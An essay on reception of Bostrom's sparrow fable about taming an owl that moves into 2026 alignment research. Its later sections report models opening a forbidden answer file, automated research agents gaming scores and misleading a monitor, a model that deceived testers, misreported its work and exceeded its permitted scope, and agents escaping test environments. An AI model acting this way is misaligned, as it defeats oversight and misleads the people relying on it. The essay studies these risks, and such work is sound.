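A mild owl might still not obey the sparrows. The Independent's 2023 article *What is superintelligence?* recalls a conversation in which Elon Musk and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson supposed that AI would treat people as pets. "They'll domesticate us," Tyson said, and he thought the machines would keep the docile humans and get rid of the violent ones. In the fable's terms, the owl would tame the sparrows. Most of them might live comfortably but never again decide anything important. If that lasted forever, it could count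 as an existential catastrophe, even though the flock had survived.

The remaining birds are working toward the second ending, but a solution would help only if the rest of the flock used it. Those birds flew off while Scronkfinkle was still talking, and they will not be more patient once they have an egg to look after. The birds who stayed behind might also discover that no sparrow can tame an owl. Their work would then help only if it persuaded the others to give up the search, which leads to the last ending.

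Calling the flock back would be hard, because Pastus has sent scouts in every direction, and one who doesn't hear could still bring home an egg. The Independent recounts a similar call in March 2023, when Musk and more than 1,000 researchers asked for a pause of at least six months in the development of powerful AI systems so that the time could go into safety research. In the fable's terms, the scouts would come home and work on taming for a while. According to the newspaper, a pause would require an improbable consensus among companies that mostly exist to make a profit.

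### Endings by later readers

A limited search found no statement by Bostrom about how the story ends. The Independent says that he "deliberately left it open-ended" because he believes humanity is still hunting for the egg. This explanation fits the closing sentence well and is probably right, but the newspaper does not quote him or give a source for it.

Few readers seem to have written their own ending. Luis Correa comes nearest in *SentioIntelligence*, with a short story that introduces a student paper on Bostrom's book, posted on a City University of New York website. The story's hero is Luca, a robot who can think and feel, in a world where the rich talk of space travel and the poor can only look up at the sky. People there have begun to retell an old story about sparrows who wanted an owl to take care of them. Luca does not want to be the owl. He leaves to explore the stars, and the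 people who remain make new rules and promise to share what they have.

One student story is slight evidence of how readers understand the fable, but Correa does add something to it. Bostrom's sparrows discuss what the owl could do for them, but none of them asks what it might want. Correa's owl, Luca, has wishes of his own, so he turns down the job and flies away. The story still avoids the control problem, because Luca is kind from the start and nobody had to make him so. Correa worries more about who gets the benefits, a question that does not arise in Bostrom's flock because everyone expects to share the owl.

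The blogger Terence Eden (2026), in *Book Review*, supplies an ending by asking Scronkfinkle after the fable, "why didn't they listen to you?", as if the story were over and had gone badly. He doubts that current language models are true artificial intelligence or have led to it, so he does not mean that the owl has arrived. He objects that so few safeguards are in place. Comparing AI to nuclear weapons, he says that the time to set up non-proliferation agreements, and the systems to monitor them, was before anyone had invented the bomb. For Eden, then, the sparrows have already made their mistake when they take off, even if the scouts never find an egg.

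## How reviewers and general readers took the fable, 2014 to 2026

### Sales and endorsements

*Superintelligence* sold well for a difficult book by a philosopher. It ranked 17th on the *New York Times* list of best-selling science books for August 2014, and early stocks ran low enough to delay some deliveries. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, announced that the book had also reached the newspaper's top 25 nonfiction e-books, ahead of Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Both rankings cover only particular kinds of book, and neither includes sales figures.

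The book also had famous admirers. Elon Musk tweeted in August 2014 that it was worth reading and that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Bill Gates said in March 2015, in an interview with the head of the Chinese search company Baidu, that he would "highly recommend" it. Sam Altman, who helped to found OpenAI a few months later, called it "the best thing I've seen on this topic" in *Machine intelligence, part 1* (Altman, 2015).

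They were praising the book as a whole and did not mention the sparrows. Altman explains the danger with his own comparison. He writes that people wash their hands without ill will toward bacteria, because they don't want bacteria to interfere with their plans. A machine might wipe people out for the same reason. The fable differs from this comparison because an owl wants something from a sparrow.

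Bostrom quotes ten endorsements of the book on his website, and none of them mentions the fable. One, from the *Telegraph*, calls the book "a damn hard read". If so, many buyers probably gave up partway through the chapters, and the one-page story before the preface may well have had more readers than any other part of the book. Nobody has counted those readers, and the nearest thing to a readership figure for any retelling is the roughly 1,161 views shown on Eden's review.

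Bostrom has added a comment above the endorsements, saying that people could have used the years since 2014 to prepare but "mostly spent the time on the couch munching potato chips". He sees some alarm now, but is unsure that it has come in time. Bostrom, whose warning resembles Scronkfinkle's in the fable, evidently won fewer followers than he wanted, despite the praise for his book.

Some journalists gave more prominence to another line from the book, about children playing with a bomb. It became the headline of Tim Adams's profile of Bostrom in the *Observer* in June 2016. Khatchadourian quotes it in his second paragraph but mentions the sparrows only after the halfway point of a very long article. Thornhill quotes it in his *Financial Times* profile, where it also appears as a display quotation, and does not mention the sparrows.

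Journalists understandably preferred the bomb, which takes one sentence and needs no explanation. But it is less useful for explaining Bostrom's advice. The children already have the bomb in their hands, so it is too late for them to decide what to do before picking it up, whereas the sparrows have yet to find an egg.

### What the retellings keep and change

The publisher's blog printed nearly the whole story, but most people who passed it on had room for only a few sentences. The physicist Marcelo Gleiser (2014) was among the first. He had only recently started the book when he wrote his October commentary, which WUNC carried.

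Gleiser's sparrows are tired of making nests and hunting for food, which makes them needier than Bostrom's, who have a well-stocked bird feeder nearby and never complain of hunger. Gleiser replaces Scronkfinkle with "a minority" who point out that the flock has no idea how to domesticate an owl, then asks how the sparrows could learn without having one. In Bostrom's version, the birds who stay behind run into this difficulty after they have started work. Gleiser raises it along with the objection, which weakens the objectors' case, because if no one can learn without an owl, the flock might as well get one.

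He ends by saying that the story of AI has no real ending either, and that the crucial question is "how we will decide to end it". This is more hopeful than the fable, since Bostrom argues that people could lose the power to decide.

Khatchadourian's version in the *New Yorker* a year later is shorter still. He keeps the key reasoning, that the sparrows put off studying how to domesticate owls because they expect finding an owl egg to be so hard, and Bostrom's statement that nobody knows how the story ends. But he leaves out Scronkfinkle and the birds who stay behind, so the whole flock seems to have overlooked the problem, whereas Bostrom's flock heard the objection and flew off anyway.

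He also makes a small addition by having the sparrows look for an egg "to steal". Bostrom's Pastus suggests an "abandoned owlet" or "maybe an egg" and doesn't mention theft. A reader of the *New Yorker* might reasonably conclude that the sparrows get into trouble because they wronged the owls, and expect an angry parent owl to appear.

In December 2015 a blogger who had found Khatchadourian's article through a friend introduced the fable, with some irony, as a story about how sparrows learned to protect their species from owls. In Khatchadourian's version, the sparrows want an owl to protect them and never learn to protect themselves from owls. In Bostrom's, the two or three birds who stay behind try to make an owl safe to live with, but they have found no method when the story stops.

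Tom Chivers told the story in the *Telegraph* in August 2014, with the owl as the sparrows' servant. Adams told it in the *Observer* two years later and mentioned the dedication to Scronkfinkle. An online summary that draws on both newspapers quotes the flock as replying, "Why not get the owl first and work out the fine details later?" Bostrom didn't write that line, and it makes the flock sillier than in his version, because Pastus never treats taming the owl as a detail.

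The summary also says that the owl would free the sparrows for a life of leisure. The description of a video in which the philosopher Peter Singer discusses the fable similarly says that the sparrows want to escape difficult labor. Bostrom's first sparrow does think about how easy life would be with an owl, but the second thinks of the old and the young. When the old and the young are left out, the story starts to look like a tale of lazy birds who get what they deserve.

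The same description calls the objector "one wise sparrow", which leaves out the fretfulness that made him easy to ignore. This reduces the fable to the obvious lesson that it is a mistake to ignore the wise.

Retellings most often leave out the birds who stay behind. Gleiser, Khatchadourian and the online summary all omit them, probably because they come after the quarrel and little happens to them. A reader of a version without them could easily take the story as advice not to go looking for an owl.

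People who copied out the whole story generally understood it as Bostrom intended. One blogger, who hoped that a superhuman AI would help to eradicate death, said the fable showed why it was "gravely important" to work out how to build a safe one. Another, in 2018, called it a parable about unregulated and uncontrolled AI. The first reading is more interesting because the blogger very much wanted a superhuman AI and did not take the fable as a reason to give up on it. However, both bloggers had the book, and Bostrom explains the fable in its preface.

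Eden makes the largest claim for the story, writing in his April 2026 review that it "should be the end of the discussion". The fable can't settle it. It may persuade a reader that sparrows should learn to tame a dangerous owl before raising one, but it contains no evidence that an advanced machine would be dangerous, or that people would be unable to correct it later. Those are the points on which Bostrom's critics disagree with him.

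Eden continues for most of 1,100 words, disputing several of Bostrom's claims. Bostrom expected that a machine able to understand language as well as an adult would be at most a short step from general intelligence, and Eden thinks language models have proved this wrong. He also doubts that people should defer to a superintelligence's opinions whenever they can, and suggests they "trust but verify". He seems to mean that the fable settles whether to take precautions but leaves everything else open.

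### Classrooms, films and translations

The fable has left a few traces in universities. A copy of Khatchadourian's article, printed in April 2020, is in a folder of course readings at the University of Southern California. Students who read it would have seen a version of the fable without Scronkfinkle. At the City University of New York, Correa says in *Field Research Paper* that the fable inspired his story about the robot Luca, but he gives its title as "The Unfinished Tale of a Sparrow", perhaps from memory. Neither case shows that a teacher assigned the fable itself, and there seem to be no figures on how many teachers have.

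A few other sites also link to the publisher's page. One link is in an academic-style reference list, and another is on a Spanish-language site that lists the extract as an article. A third is from a writer who calls the fable "piquant" and compares people to sparrows trying to "breed" an owl, whereas Bostrom's sparrows only look for one. The change slightly improves the comparison, since people make their machines rather than find them.

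The Spanish link leads to the English text. Translated editions of *Superintelligence* presumably include the fable, but there seems to be no count of its readers in other languages and no study of whether the joke in a name like Scronkfinkle works in translation.

A limited search found no animation of the sparrows, but there are at least two of Bostrom's earlier story about a dragon. Danaylov (2013), in *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant*, shared a ten-minute version more than a year before the sparrows appeared in print. The popular video maker CGP Grey released another in 2018, which the blog kottke.org recommended in a post also called *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant*.

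The dragon fable is better material for a film because it has a monster to fight and ends in victory. Most of the sparrow fable is conversation, and because the story is unfinished, an animator would have to either stop just as the audience wanted to know what happened or make up an ending. Bostrom's website also gives the dragon fable its own entry among his selected papers, while readers have to find the sparrow fable inside a book.

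### A test on some acquaintances

The only known attempt to find out whether newcomers understand the fable took place in September 2014, when an online reading group was working through *Superintelligence*. The first week's reading began with the fable. One member called it "a very clean intro to the idea of AI risk" and wrote that even someone who had never read about the subject would get a good idea of where the book was going from the story and the title.

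The member then checked by giving the fable and the book's title to "a bunch of acquaintances", and added the result to the original comment. Most of them had missed Bostrom's point by a wide margin. They tended to read the fable as a story about the "futility of subjugating nature to humanity's whims". The member found this worrying for anyone who hoped to make the case about AI to laypeople.

The comment leaves out how many acquaintances there were, who they were and what question they answered. They may have seen the subtitle, *Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which would have given them a useful hint. The person who ran the test also judged the answers.

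"Most" of an unknown number of acquaintances also cannot support an estimate of how many people would miss the point. If, purely for illustration, six of eight acquaintances missed it, a 95 percent confidence interval for the share of people who would miss it would run from about 35 to 97 percent, even if the eight were a random sample of the public. The actual readers were one person's friends or colleagues. They read no second text for comparison, so nobody can tell whether the fable did worse than another story about AI would have, or whether these readers were in a hurry.

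The result still deserves some weight. The member had just predicted the opposite in public, so any bias in judging the answers would probably have favored the fable. The prediction was also that even a complete newcomer would understand the story, so a handful who didn't are enough to refute that prediction, though too few to show how common the failure is.

The acquaintances' reading was understandable. They correctly saw that the sparrows stood for people, but they had to guess what the owl stood for, and the language around it is all about animals. Scronkfinkle wants to study "owl-domestication and owl-taming", and humans have domesticated and tamed wild animals for thousands of years. Nothing suggests that the owl stands for an invention, because the sparrows build only nests and hope to find an owl egg.

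The fable's only technical phrase, "the control problem", comes at the very end, and only readers who already know the subject will recognize it. The book's title does little to help newcomers, since "superintelligence" was not an everyday word in 2014 and they might think it refers to the owl, a bird with a reputation for wisdom.

The publisher seems to have expected the fable to puzzle some readers. It opens its introduction to Bostrom's extract with "Owls and robots. Nature and computers." and admits that the two might not seem to belong together, before explaining that the subject is machines. The acquaintances, who had no such introduction, thought of nature rather than computers.

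They could also have got the "futility" from the text. Scronkfinkle says that the owl will "surely" be the flock's undoing. The birds who stay behind find their task exceedingly hard, and the story stops before they make any progress. A reader who expects a fable to have a moral and does not find one will supply a familiar one, such as that people should leave wild things alone.

This reading gets the danger right but reverses Bostrom's advice. If mastering nature is futile, the sparrows should give up the search, and so should the two or three who are working on taming. Bostrom wants those two or three to succeed and the flock to eventually have its owl. A policy maker who took the acquaintances' moral from the fable would see little reason to fund alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

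The mistake should not last long for a reader of the book, because the preface begins on the next page or so, and there Bostrom says plainly that the subject is machines. It could last much longer for someone who meets the fable on its own. The published retellings don't show how often that happens, because their writers already knew what the owl meant and usually told their readers in the next sentence. Gleiser compares the sparrows' story directly with that of intelligent machines, and Khatchadourian says the parable introduces the question of whether an AI would escape human control.

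Nobody seems to have repeated the test or otherwise surveyed readers about the fable. A repeat in 2026 might well go better, since many more people now have AI in mind when they hear about a powerful helper that could turn on its owners. A proper test would be cheap to run. Half the readers could get the fable with the title and half without, and everyone could answer the same question about what the flock should have done.

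### Readers of a later book

*AI Book Club recording of 'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies'* (Johnson, 2026) is a fuller record of ordinary readers arguing about parables. Tom Johnson's club met on 15 March 2026 to discuss the 2025 book of that name by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and they tell many stories, including a long one about an AI called Sable.

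In the transcript, the group is less cleanly split over the stories than in the AI-written summary published with the recording. Sharon, who had not finished the book, found the parables off-putting and thought they diluted what might have been a more cogent argument. Molly called them "a bright spot". After reading so many conflicting books about AI, she was glad to be told a story, but she still did not know what she thought of the argument. Sanam liked the stories too, and the book convinced her "quite well" that things could go badly wrong.

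Others changed their minds or liked only some of the stories. Johnson's first reaction was that "these aren't real arguments" and that the parables could be twisted to support any conclusion. He softened when he considered that the authors were pioneers of the field and that he could not expect much evidence on such a subject. Dan pointed out that no one could prove the Sable scenario would or would not happen, and that the stories appealed to the emotions. He enjoyed the book more once he accepted this. Shari liked the short parables but dismissed the Sable story as "just bad science fiction".

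Six people in a book club are no better a sample than one person's acquaintances, and they were discussing different stories, but their complaints were of another kind. In the part of the discussion about parables, no one seems to have wondered what the stories were about. This is unsurprising, because the book's title gives away its conclusion and the authors argue for it in plain prose between the stories. The club members understood the parables but disagreed about whether they proved anything. Molly enjoyed them thoroughly and was no closer to agreeing with the authors, which is a reason to be cautious about judging the sparrow fable by how much readers like it.

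## Whether owl-taming can be studied without an owl

The sparrows who stay behind soon agree with Pastus that taming an owl is hard, especially without one "to practice on". Bostrom concedes almost nothing else to Pastus, but this concession is awkward because if the sparrows can learn very little without an owl, they have a reason to go and get one.

Readers in 2014 were in much the same position as the sparrows, who had no owl to practise on, since nobody had a machine with anything near general intelligence. Researchers now work with language models that can write software, mislead their users and break rules, so there is some evidence about what people can learn about controlling AI from its early versions.

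### An argument among readers

KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence Reading Group* (2014) opened an online discussion of the book's first chapter on 16 September. A few readers, most of them posting under usernames, soon argued about the owl.

John_Maxwell liked the story but thought the sparrows should get an owl to study. He proposed that they "precommit to kill the young owl before it got too large", experiment on it in the meantime, and repeat this with many young owls until they could tame one reliably. He expected little from research without an owl, which he compared to zoology without animals or botany without plants.

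This is a better plan than Pastus's, because it sets a deadline in advance and lets no owl grow up until the method works.

Another reader, lukeprog, asked, "But will all the sparrows be so cautious?" The plan fails if a single bird keeps its owlet too long, perhaps because the owlet is useful or the bird has grown fond of it. If ten nests each raise an owlet, and each nest is 95 percent likely to kill it in time, the chance that all ten do so is about 60 percent.

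lukeprog also denied that research needs a specimen. People study quantum computing without quantum computers, he wrote, and Turing learned a lot about computers before any existed. Lampson began work on covert channels, by which a program can leak information through means that nobody intended for communication, decades before anyone exploited them in the wild. NASA analyzes a Mars rover at length although it cannot test the rover where it will be used.

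NASA and Lampson are weaker parallels to the sparrows, because NASA can build the rover and drive it around on Earth, and Lampson had computers to think about and lacked only the attackers. Turing and the quantum theorists are closer, because their machines did not exist. But they could describe those machines exactly, Turing with a mathematical definition and the quantum theorists with known laws of physics, and then prove things about them. Researchers can learn a lot about something they don't have if they can describe it well, but the sparrows have no theory of owls, and in 2014 nobody had a good description of a superintelligence.

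John_Maxwell's plan also doesn't explain how the sparrows would know when an owl is getting too large. Elsewhere in the thread, NxGenSentience asked why builders could not stop at human level, and suggested putting the first machines' programs on chips the machines could not rewrite, leaving out all network connections, and monitoring the machines through an outgoing signal they could not control. leplen replied that anyone able to build a human-level machine would probably know enough to keep going, and that a machine on such chips could still copy itself onto ordinary computers as software. An owl capable of a treacherous turn would also have reason to appear smaller than it was.

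### Made rather than found

The commenter gallabytes, who had tried the fable on acquaintances, thought that John_Maxwell's argument held for owls but not for AI, where people have "the luxury and challenge of making the thing from scratch". If all went well, gallabytes wrote, the AI would be "born tamed". Ben Pace replied that not all analogies are perfect and that this one still got the main point across.

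Bostrom recognised that people, unlike the sparrows, can design the thing they will have to control. In the preface he counts it as people's one advantage that "we get to build the stuff". The sparrows must take an owl that already has a taste for small birds, but a programmer could in principle build an AI without a similarly dangerous desire.

Leaving this out weakens the fable, but including it would not help Pastus's argument. An owl can be born tamed only if somebody knows how to tame it before it hatches. Builders therefore have to finish the work even earlier than the sparrows, who could try to train a chick. But builders can make a small owl, find out what is wrong with it and make the next one differently.

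Developers also have less control over how today's AI turns out than engineers have over a bridge. *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, Booth's article in *Time*, describes the usual method. Developers first teach a model to predict words, then give it tasks and reward it for success, regardless of how it succeeded. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, gave models mathematical puzzles and a file containing the answers, and told them not to open the file. Ordinary training, which rewarded correct answers, taught the models to open it almost every time, though nobody had chosen that habit.

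Goodfire's remedy, announced in November 2026, penalizes the model when a small detector finds internal activity that resembles cheating. According to Booth, the company says this sharply reduces cheating. It has tried the technique only on models about a three-hundredth the size of the largest, so the result supports gallabytes's view only for models that small. Goodfire expects the detectors to work better in larger models but has not yet tested this.

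Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that superintelligence would present a problem even if training worked perfectly and a machine did exactly what its makers asked, because they might not know what to ask for. He imagines that ants had once been able to align humans with ants' interests, and writes seven short memoirs by the resulting humans. He grants that the analogy is "very much broken" in one respect, since ants did not make humans, whereas AI is "of our own creation". He doesn't think this matters, because he is asking what success would look like, not how to achieve it.

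In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, jobs that ants understand. When a disease kills the colonies, no human thinks to study it. In the second, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten ants, so they farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies. In another, the humans identify a deadly fungus but may take only actions that ants could recognize, which rules out an antifungal. The last memoir has a "Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences", which has decided that ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light.

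All these humans were, in a way, born tamed, and the ants still did not get what they would have wanted. But most of the memoirs describe lost opportunities, and the ants that die of the fungus would have died without human help too. Only the anteater farms clearly leave the ants worse off than they would be without humans. Conitzer allows that people might settle for some of the other outcomes. A flock that wanted only to survive could accept an owl that minded the nests, chased the cat and never did anything a sparrow could not understand.

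Conitzer's argument is also about a machine as far above people as people are above ants. If people could understand a superintelligence's plans with enough time and help, they could go on correcting it. He thinks such understanding is unlikely, and points out that physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics after a century, but he doesn't claim to have ruled it out.

### How long the owl stays small

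The earlier model of the race gave the flock a one-in-three chance of solving taming before the egg arrived. It also included a period when the young owl was harmless, but having an owl to study didn't speed up the sparrows' work. In a small extension, again an illustration with invented numbers, the sparrows can learn from the owl.

Suppose the egg comes first. The owl then stays harmless for w years, and during that time the sparrows solve taming at a rate r, which may be higher than before because they have an owl to work with. Their chance of a solution within w years is 1 − exp(−rw), so their total chance of success is:

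P = 1/3 + (2/3)(1 − exp(−rw))

If practice would produce a solution in five years on average, r is 0.2 per year. P is then about 0.55 with two harmless years, but remains 1/3 with none, no matter how much the sparrows could have learned from the owl.

| Average time to solve taming with an owl | Owl harmless for 6 months | Owl harmless for 2 years | Owl harmless for 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years (practice does not help) | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
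| 5 years | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| 1 year | 0.60 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The chance of success depends only on the product of r and w, so keeping the owl small for twice as long helps as much as learning twice as fast. For a 90% chance of success at the five-year rate, the flock would need the owl to stay harmless for about nine and a half years.

The 2014 argument was therefore about w and r. John_Maxwell thought that r was far higher with an owl than without one, and he wanted to extend w by using one owlet after another. Five owlets with two safe years each would give ten years of practice and a 91 percent chance, if none escaped. lukeprog doubted that w would be that long with careless sparrows around, and thought the birds could make decent progress before they had an owl.

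Nobody has measured w for real AI, but some informed people now think it is short. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano, who helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible, as seeing "a reasonable chance" that systems people could hardly control will exist within a year. That is one expert's judgment, and he doesn't claim to have a model behind it. Mowshowitz's *AI #193* reports that in the same month the AI company Anthropic warned in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Companies have legal reasons to include many warnings in such filings, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds.

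The formula also implicitly assumes that a solution the sparrows find while the owl is small will still work on the adult. If it doesn't, the flock could have a very high r and be no safer.

### Practice on real models

When *Superintelligence* came out, the few people working full time on the control problem mostly did theoretical work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small non-profit in California, studied the mathematics of idealized reasoners and hoped for results that would apply to minds much more capable than any that existed then.

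Christiano suggested a different starting point in a 2016 essay, which Morgan S (2026) revisited on its tenth anniversary in *Prosaic AI alignment*. He thought that powerful AI might turn out to be "prosaic", meaning built without fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. Researchers would then have no excuse for waiting, because they could already see roughly what they would have to align. But he also warned that people might build such a machine without learning anything that made alignment easier. The sparrows could raise an owl and still know no more about taming it than a flock without one. Morgan S credits the essay with helping to make experimental work the standard approach.

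The laboratories now hope that their models will do some of the research as well as being its subject. Anthropic made the case in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026). Models already help develop their successors, so alignment research may fall behind unless they can speed it up too. This is close to Good's idea of a machine docile enough to explain how to control it, except that the laboratories would get there through a series of models, each a little more capable than the last.

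The April study examined a small version of the sparrows' problem. Researchers had a weak language model teach a stronger one. The weak model represented people, and the strong one represented a machine smarter than they are. A score of 0 meant the student did no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 meant it did as well as it possibly could. Two human researchers spent a week on four promising methods from earlier work and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which shared their findings in a forum, reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work. Their work cost about $18,000.

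The agents' best method also worked on mathematics (0.94) and, less well, on programming (0.47). But when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model, it produced no statistically significant improvement. Some agents gamed the test. One found that the most common answer to a mathematical problem was usually right, so it told the student to give that answer and ignore the teacher. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, and concludes that people need to inspect automated researchers' methods as well as their results. It also warns that the models' ideas could become much harder to verify over time, and sparrows might be unable to check a grown owl's ideas at all.

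In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) published a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten faults of language models, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and obedience to disguised harmful requests, and had five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 work on each fault in a small open model. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method, ran it in about 30 minutes on one processor, and saw the score before trying again. It could continue for up to 48 hours.

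The score measured how much of the distance to perfection a method had covered:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

A model that scored 0.40 before training and 0.91 afterwards, for instance, would have closed 85 percent of the gap. The researchers used three to five tests for each fault and combined the results by a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any one test shows no improvement. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and they hid one further test from the agents. They also barred the agents from using test data or having the small model imitate a stronger one, such as Claude.

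The best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The methods the researchers selected still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior, the trained models did better in almost every comparison.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas and gave each up to eight hours. The agents did better on all seven faults for which people submitted ideas, and they passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed an average of 85 percent of the gap over several runs, while six human proposals averaged 20 percent. Those averages overstate the agents' advantage, since Anthropic also reports that their best method was only 20 percent better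 than the best human one. The agents could also learn from roughly 150 scored attempts, while the humans got one each and could not revise it. Chen and colleagues do not treat the comparison as a direct contest, and suggest that agents find promising methods for people to refine.

The last experiment in the study comes closest to the laboratories' plan. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, before most of that model's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. A weaker model had improved a stronger one, but the two score 156 and 158 on an index of general ability, a far smaller difference than the one between the fable's sparrows and an owl.

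Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the model resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a lucky score, and in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. None of the 39 became a reported result. The monitor depends partly on models writing down what they are doing, and Anthropic warns that future models might not do this.

An earlier version of the study, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, had a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which fits the evidence better. The agents had a score to improve because other researchers had already described each fault and built tests for it. The study and a similar but smaller result from March, in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), are good evidence that practice on today's models raises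 r for faults that people can measure. For a fault that nobody has noticed, the agents have no score to improve, and r could still be close to zero.

### An owlet that failed its tests

In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release the following month. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, writes that the model showed more deceptive behavior in internal tests than its predecessor, sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

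This is roughly what John_Maxwell recommended, and it worked in that the company found the fault before the public had the model. It is also evidence against the most pessimistic view of practice, that a dangerous young owl never gives itself away. This one did, at least in part, though no test can show how many other faults it hid.

The failure also suggests that agents may become harder to control as they become more capable. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. It was less likely to give up before finishing a job, and Jain said it was hard to balance that persistence with keeping an agent within its permitted scope. The sparrows might have the same trouble with an owl that was too eager to help.

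OpenAI also plans to keep its owl, the model underlying GPT-6.1 Astra, for later versions, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The company will look for the cause of the faults and use further training to reward better conduct, the article says. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* notes that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November, less than eight weeks later. OpenAI may have found the cause and fixed it, or the new model may have learned to pass the tests, and the speed of the release does not settle which.

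In several incidents during 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environments and into other organizations' systems, and OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after one of them. OpenAI has since required a model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it inside the company. That change is sensible because a model, like an owl still in the nest, may be able to do damage before it is released.

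Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has described the company's policy in terms that fit the two-rate model fairly well. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes him as saying OpenAI would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". But the same agents can speed up both capabilities and alignment. Chen and colleagues expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability once the important faults appear only in jobs that last for days, because researchers will need many long, expensive trials to observe them.

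### From young owls to grown ones

All the experiments described here used models that people could still test, retrain or withhold. They are directly relevant to the safety of those models, but to superintelligence only to the extent that the methods still work when people can no longer check the results.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis and colleagues, 2026) addresses this limit. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of the paper, an automated researcher can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because people with flawed judgment miss its mistakes. Chen and colleagues avoided this danger by choosing tasks with tests, and they say their results may not extend to research without tests. But the sparrows' problem with a grown owl is that they cannot check its work.

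Conitzer reaches a similar conclusion from the example of the ants. He thinks the approaches that allow informative experiments today are less likely to apply to a true superintelligence, and that some researchers are "looking where the light is". He does not call this foolish, because they may still learn something and lesser machines could be dangerous enough to justify the work. He is surely right that a good result on today's models should not count as a solution for all later ones. But if superintelligence arrives in small steps, each generation of models will resemble the last, and practice should carry over better than from ants to humans.

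In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub, judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. The two opinions are consistent because, in the fable's terms, raising several agreeable owlets may not show how a grown owl will behave.

Later reports give reasons to qualify even the first opinion. In lectures included in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano describes the available fixes as "promising but partial", and Wiblin says in the introduction that models penalized for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Practice can then mislead the sparrows, who see less bad behavior but cannot tell whether they have removed it or taught the owl to hide it. Mowshowitz (2026) also reports in *AI #194* that GPT-6 Astra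 underperforms on safety research tasks. If that finding holds up, a laboratory that relied on such a model for its alignment research would be getting less help than it thought.

Some researchers still study owl-taming without an owl. Christiano now leads the Alignment Research Center, which is developing a theoretical approach as a backup in case current methods fail completely.

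## What the fable leaves out: the cost of waiting and rival searchers

Research on taming takes time, but the sparrows in the fable lose nothing by waiting, and none of them dies while the flock makes up its mind. There is also only one flock, so no other birds can get to an owl first. Bostrom has written elsewhere about the harm of delay and about competition, and both make Scronkfinkle's advice harder to follow.

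### The argument for hurrying

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that the right speed depends partly on whose lives count. On a *person-affecting view*, outcomes matter only for people who exist or will exist anyway. *Superintelligence 27*, the online reading group's guide to the chapter, summarizes his argument that this view "favors speed" because people alive today may die in the next century and advanced technology might save them. On an impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might be born later, a delay of a few decades is a small loss compared with extinction.

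The fable doesn't specify which view the sparrows hold. "The flock" could mean the birds on the branch that evening or a line of sparrows that might continue for thousands of years. The old birds have a strong reason to hurry only on the first meaning.

The fable doesn't explain why Bostrom told the Royal Society audience in 2015 that never having the owl would be "tragic", since without it the sparrows would go on building their own nests.

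### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom calculated how much danger would be worth accepting for the sake of people alive now. Marginal Revolution, a widely read economics blog, reprinted the abstract in February 2026 under the same title.

Bostrom objects to comparing superintelligence with Russian roulette, because a person who refuses to play roulette is safe. He compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether to have a risky operation for a disease that will otherwise kill him. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom replies to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

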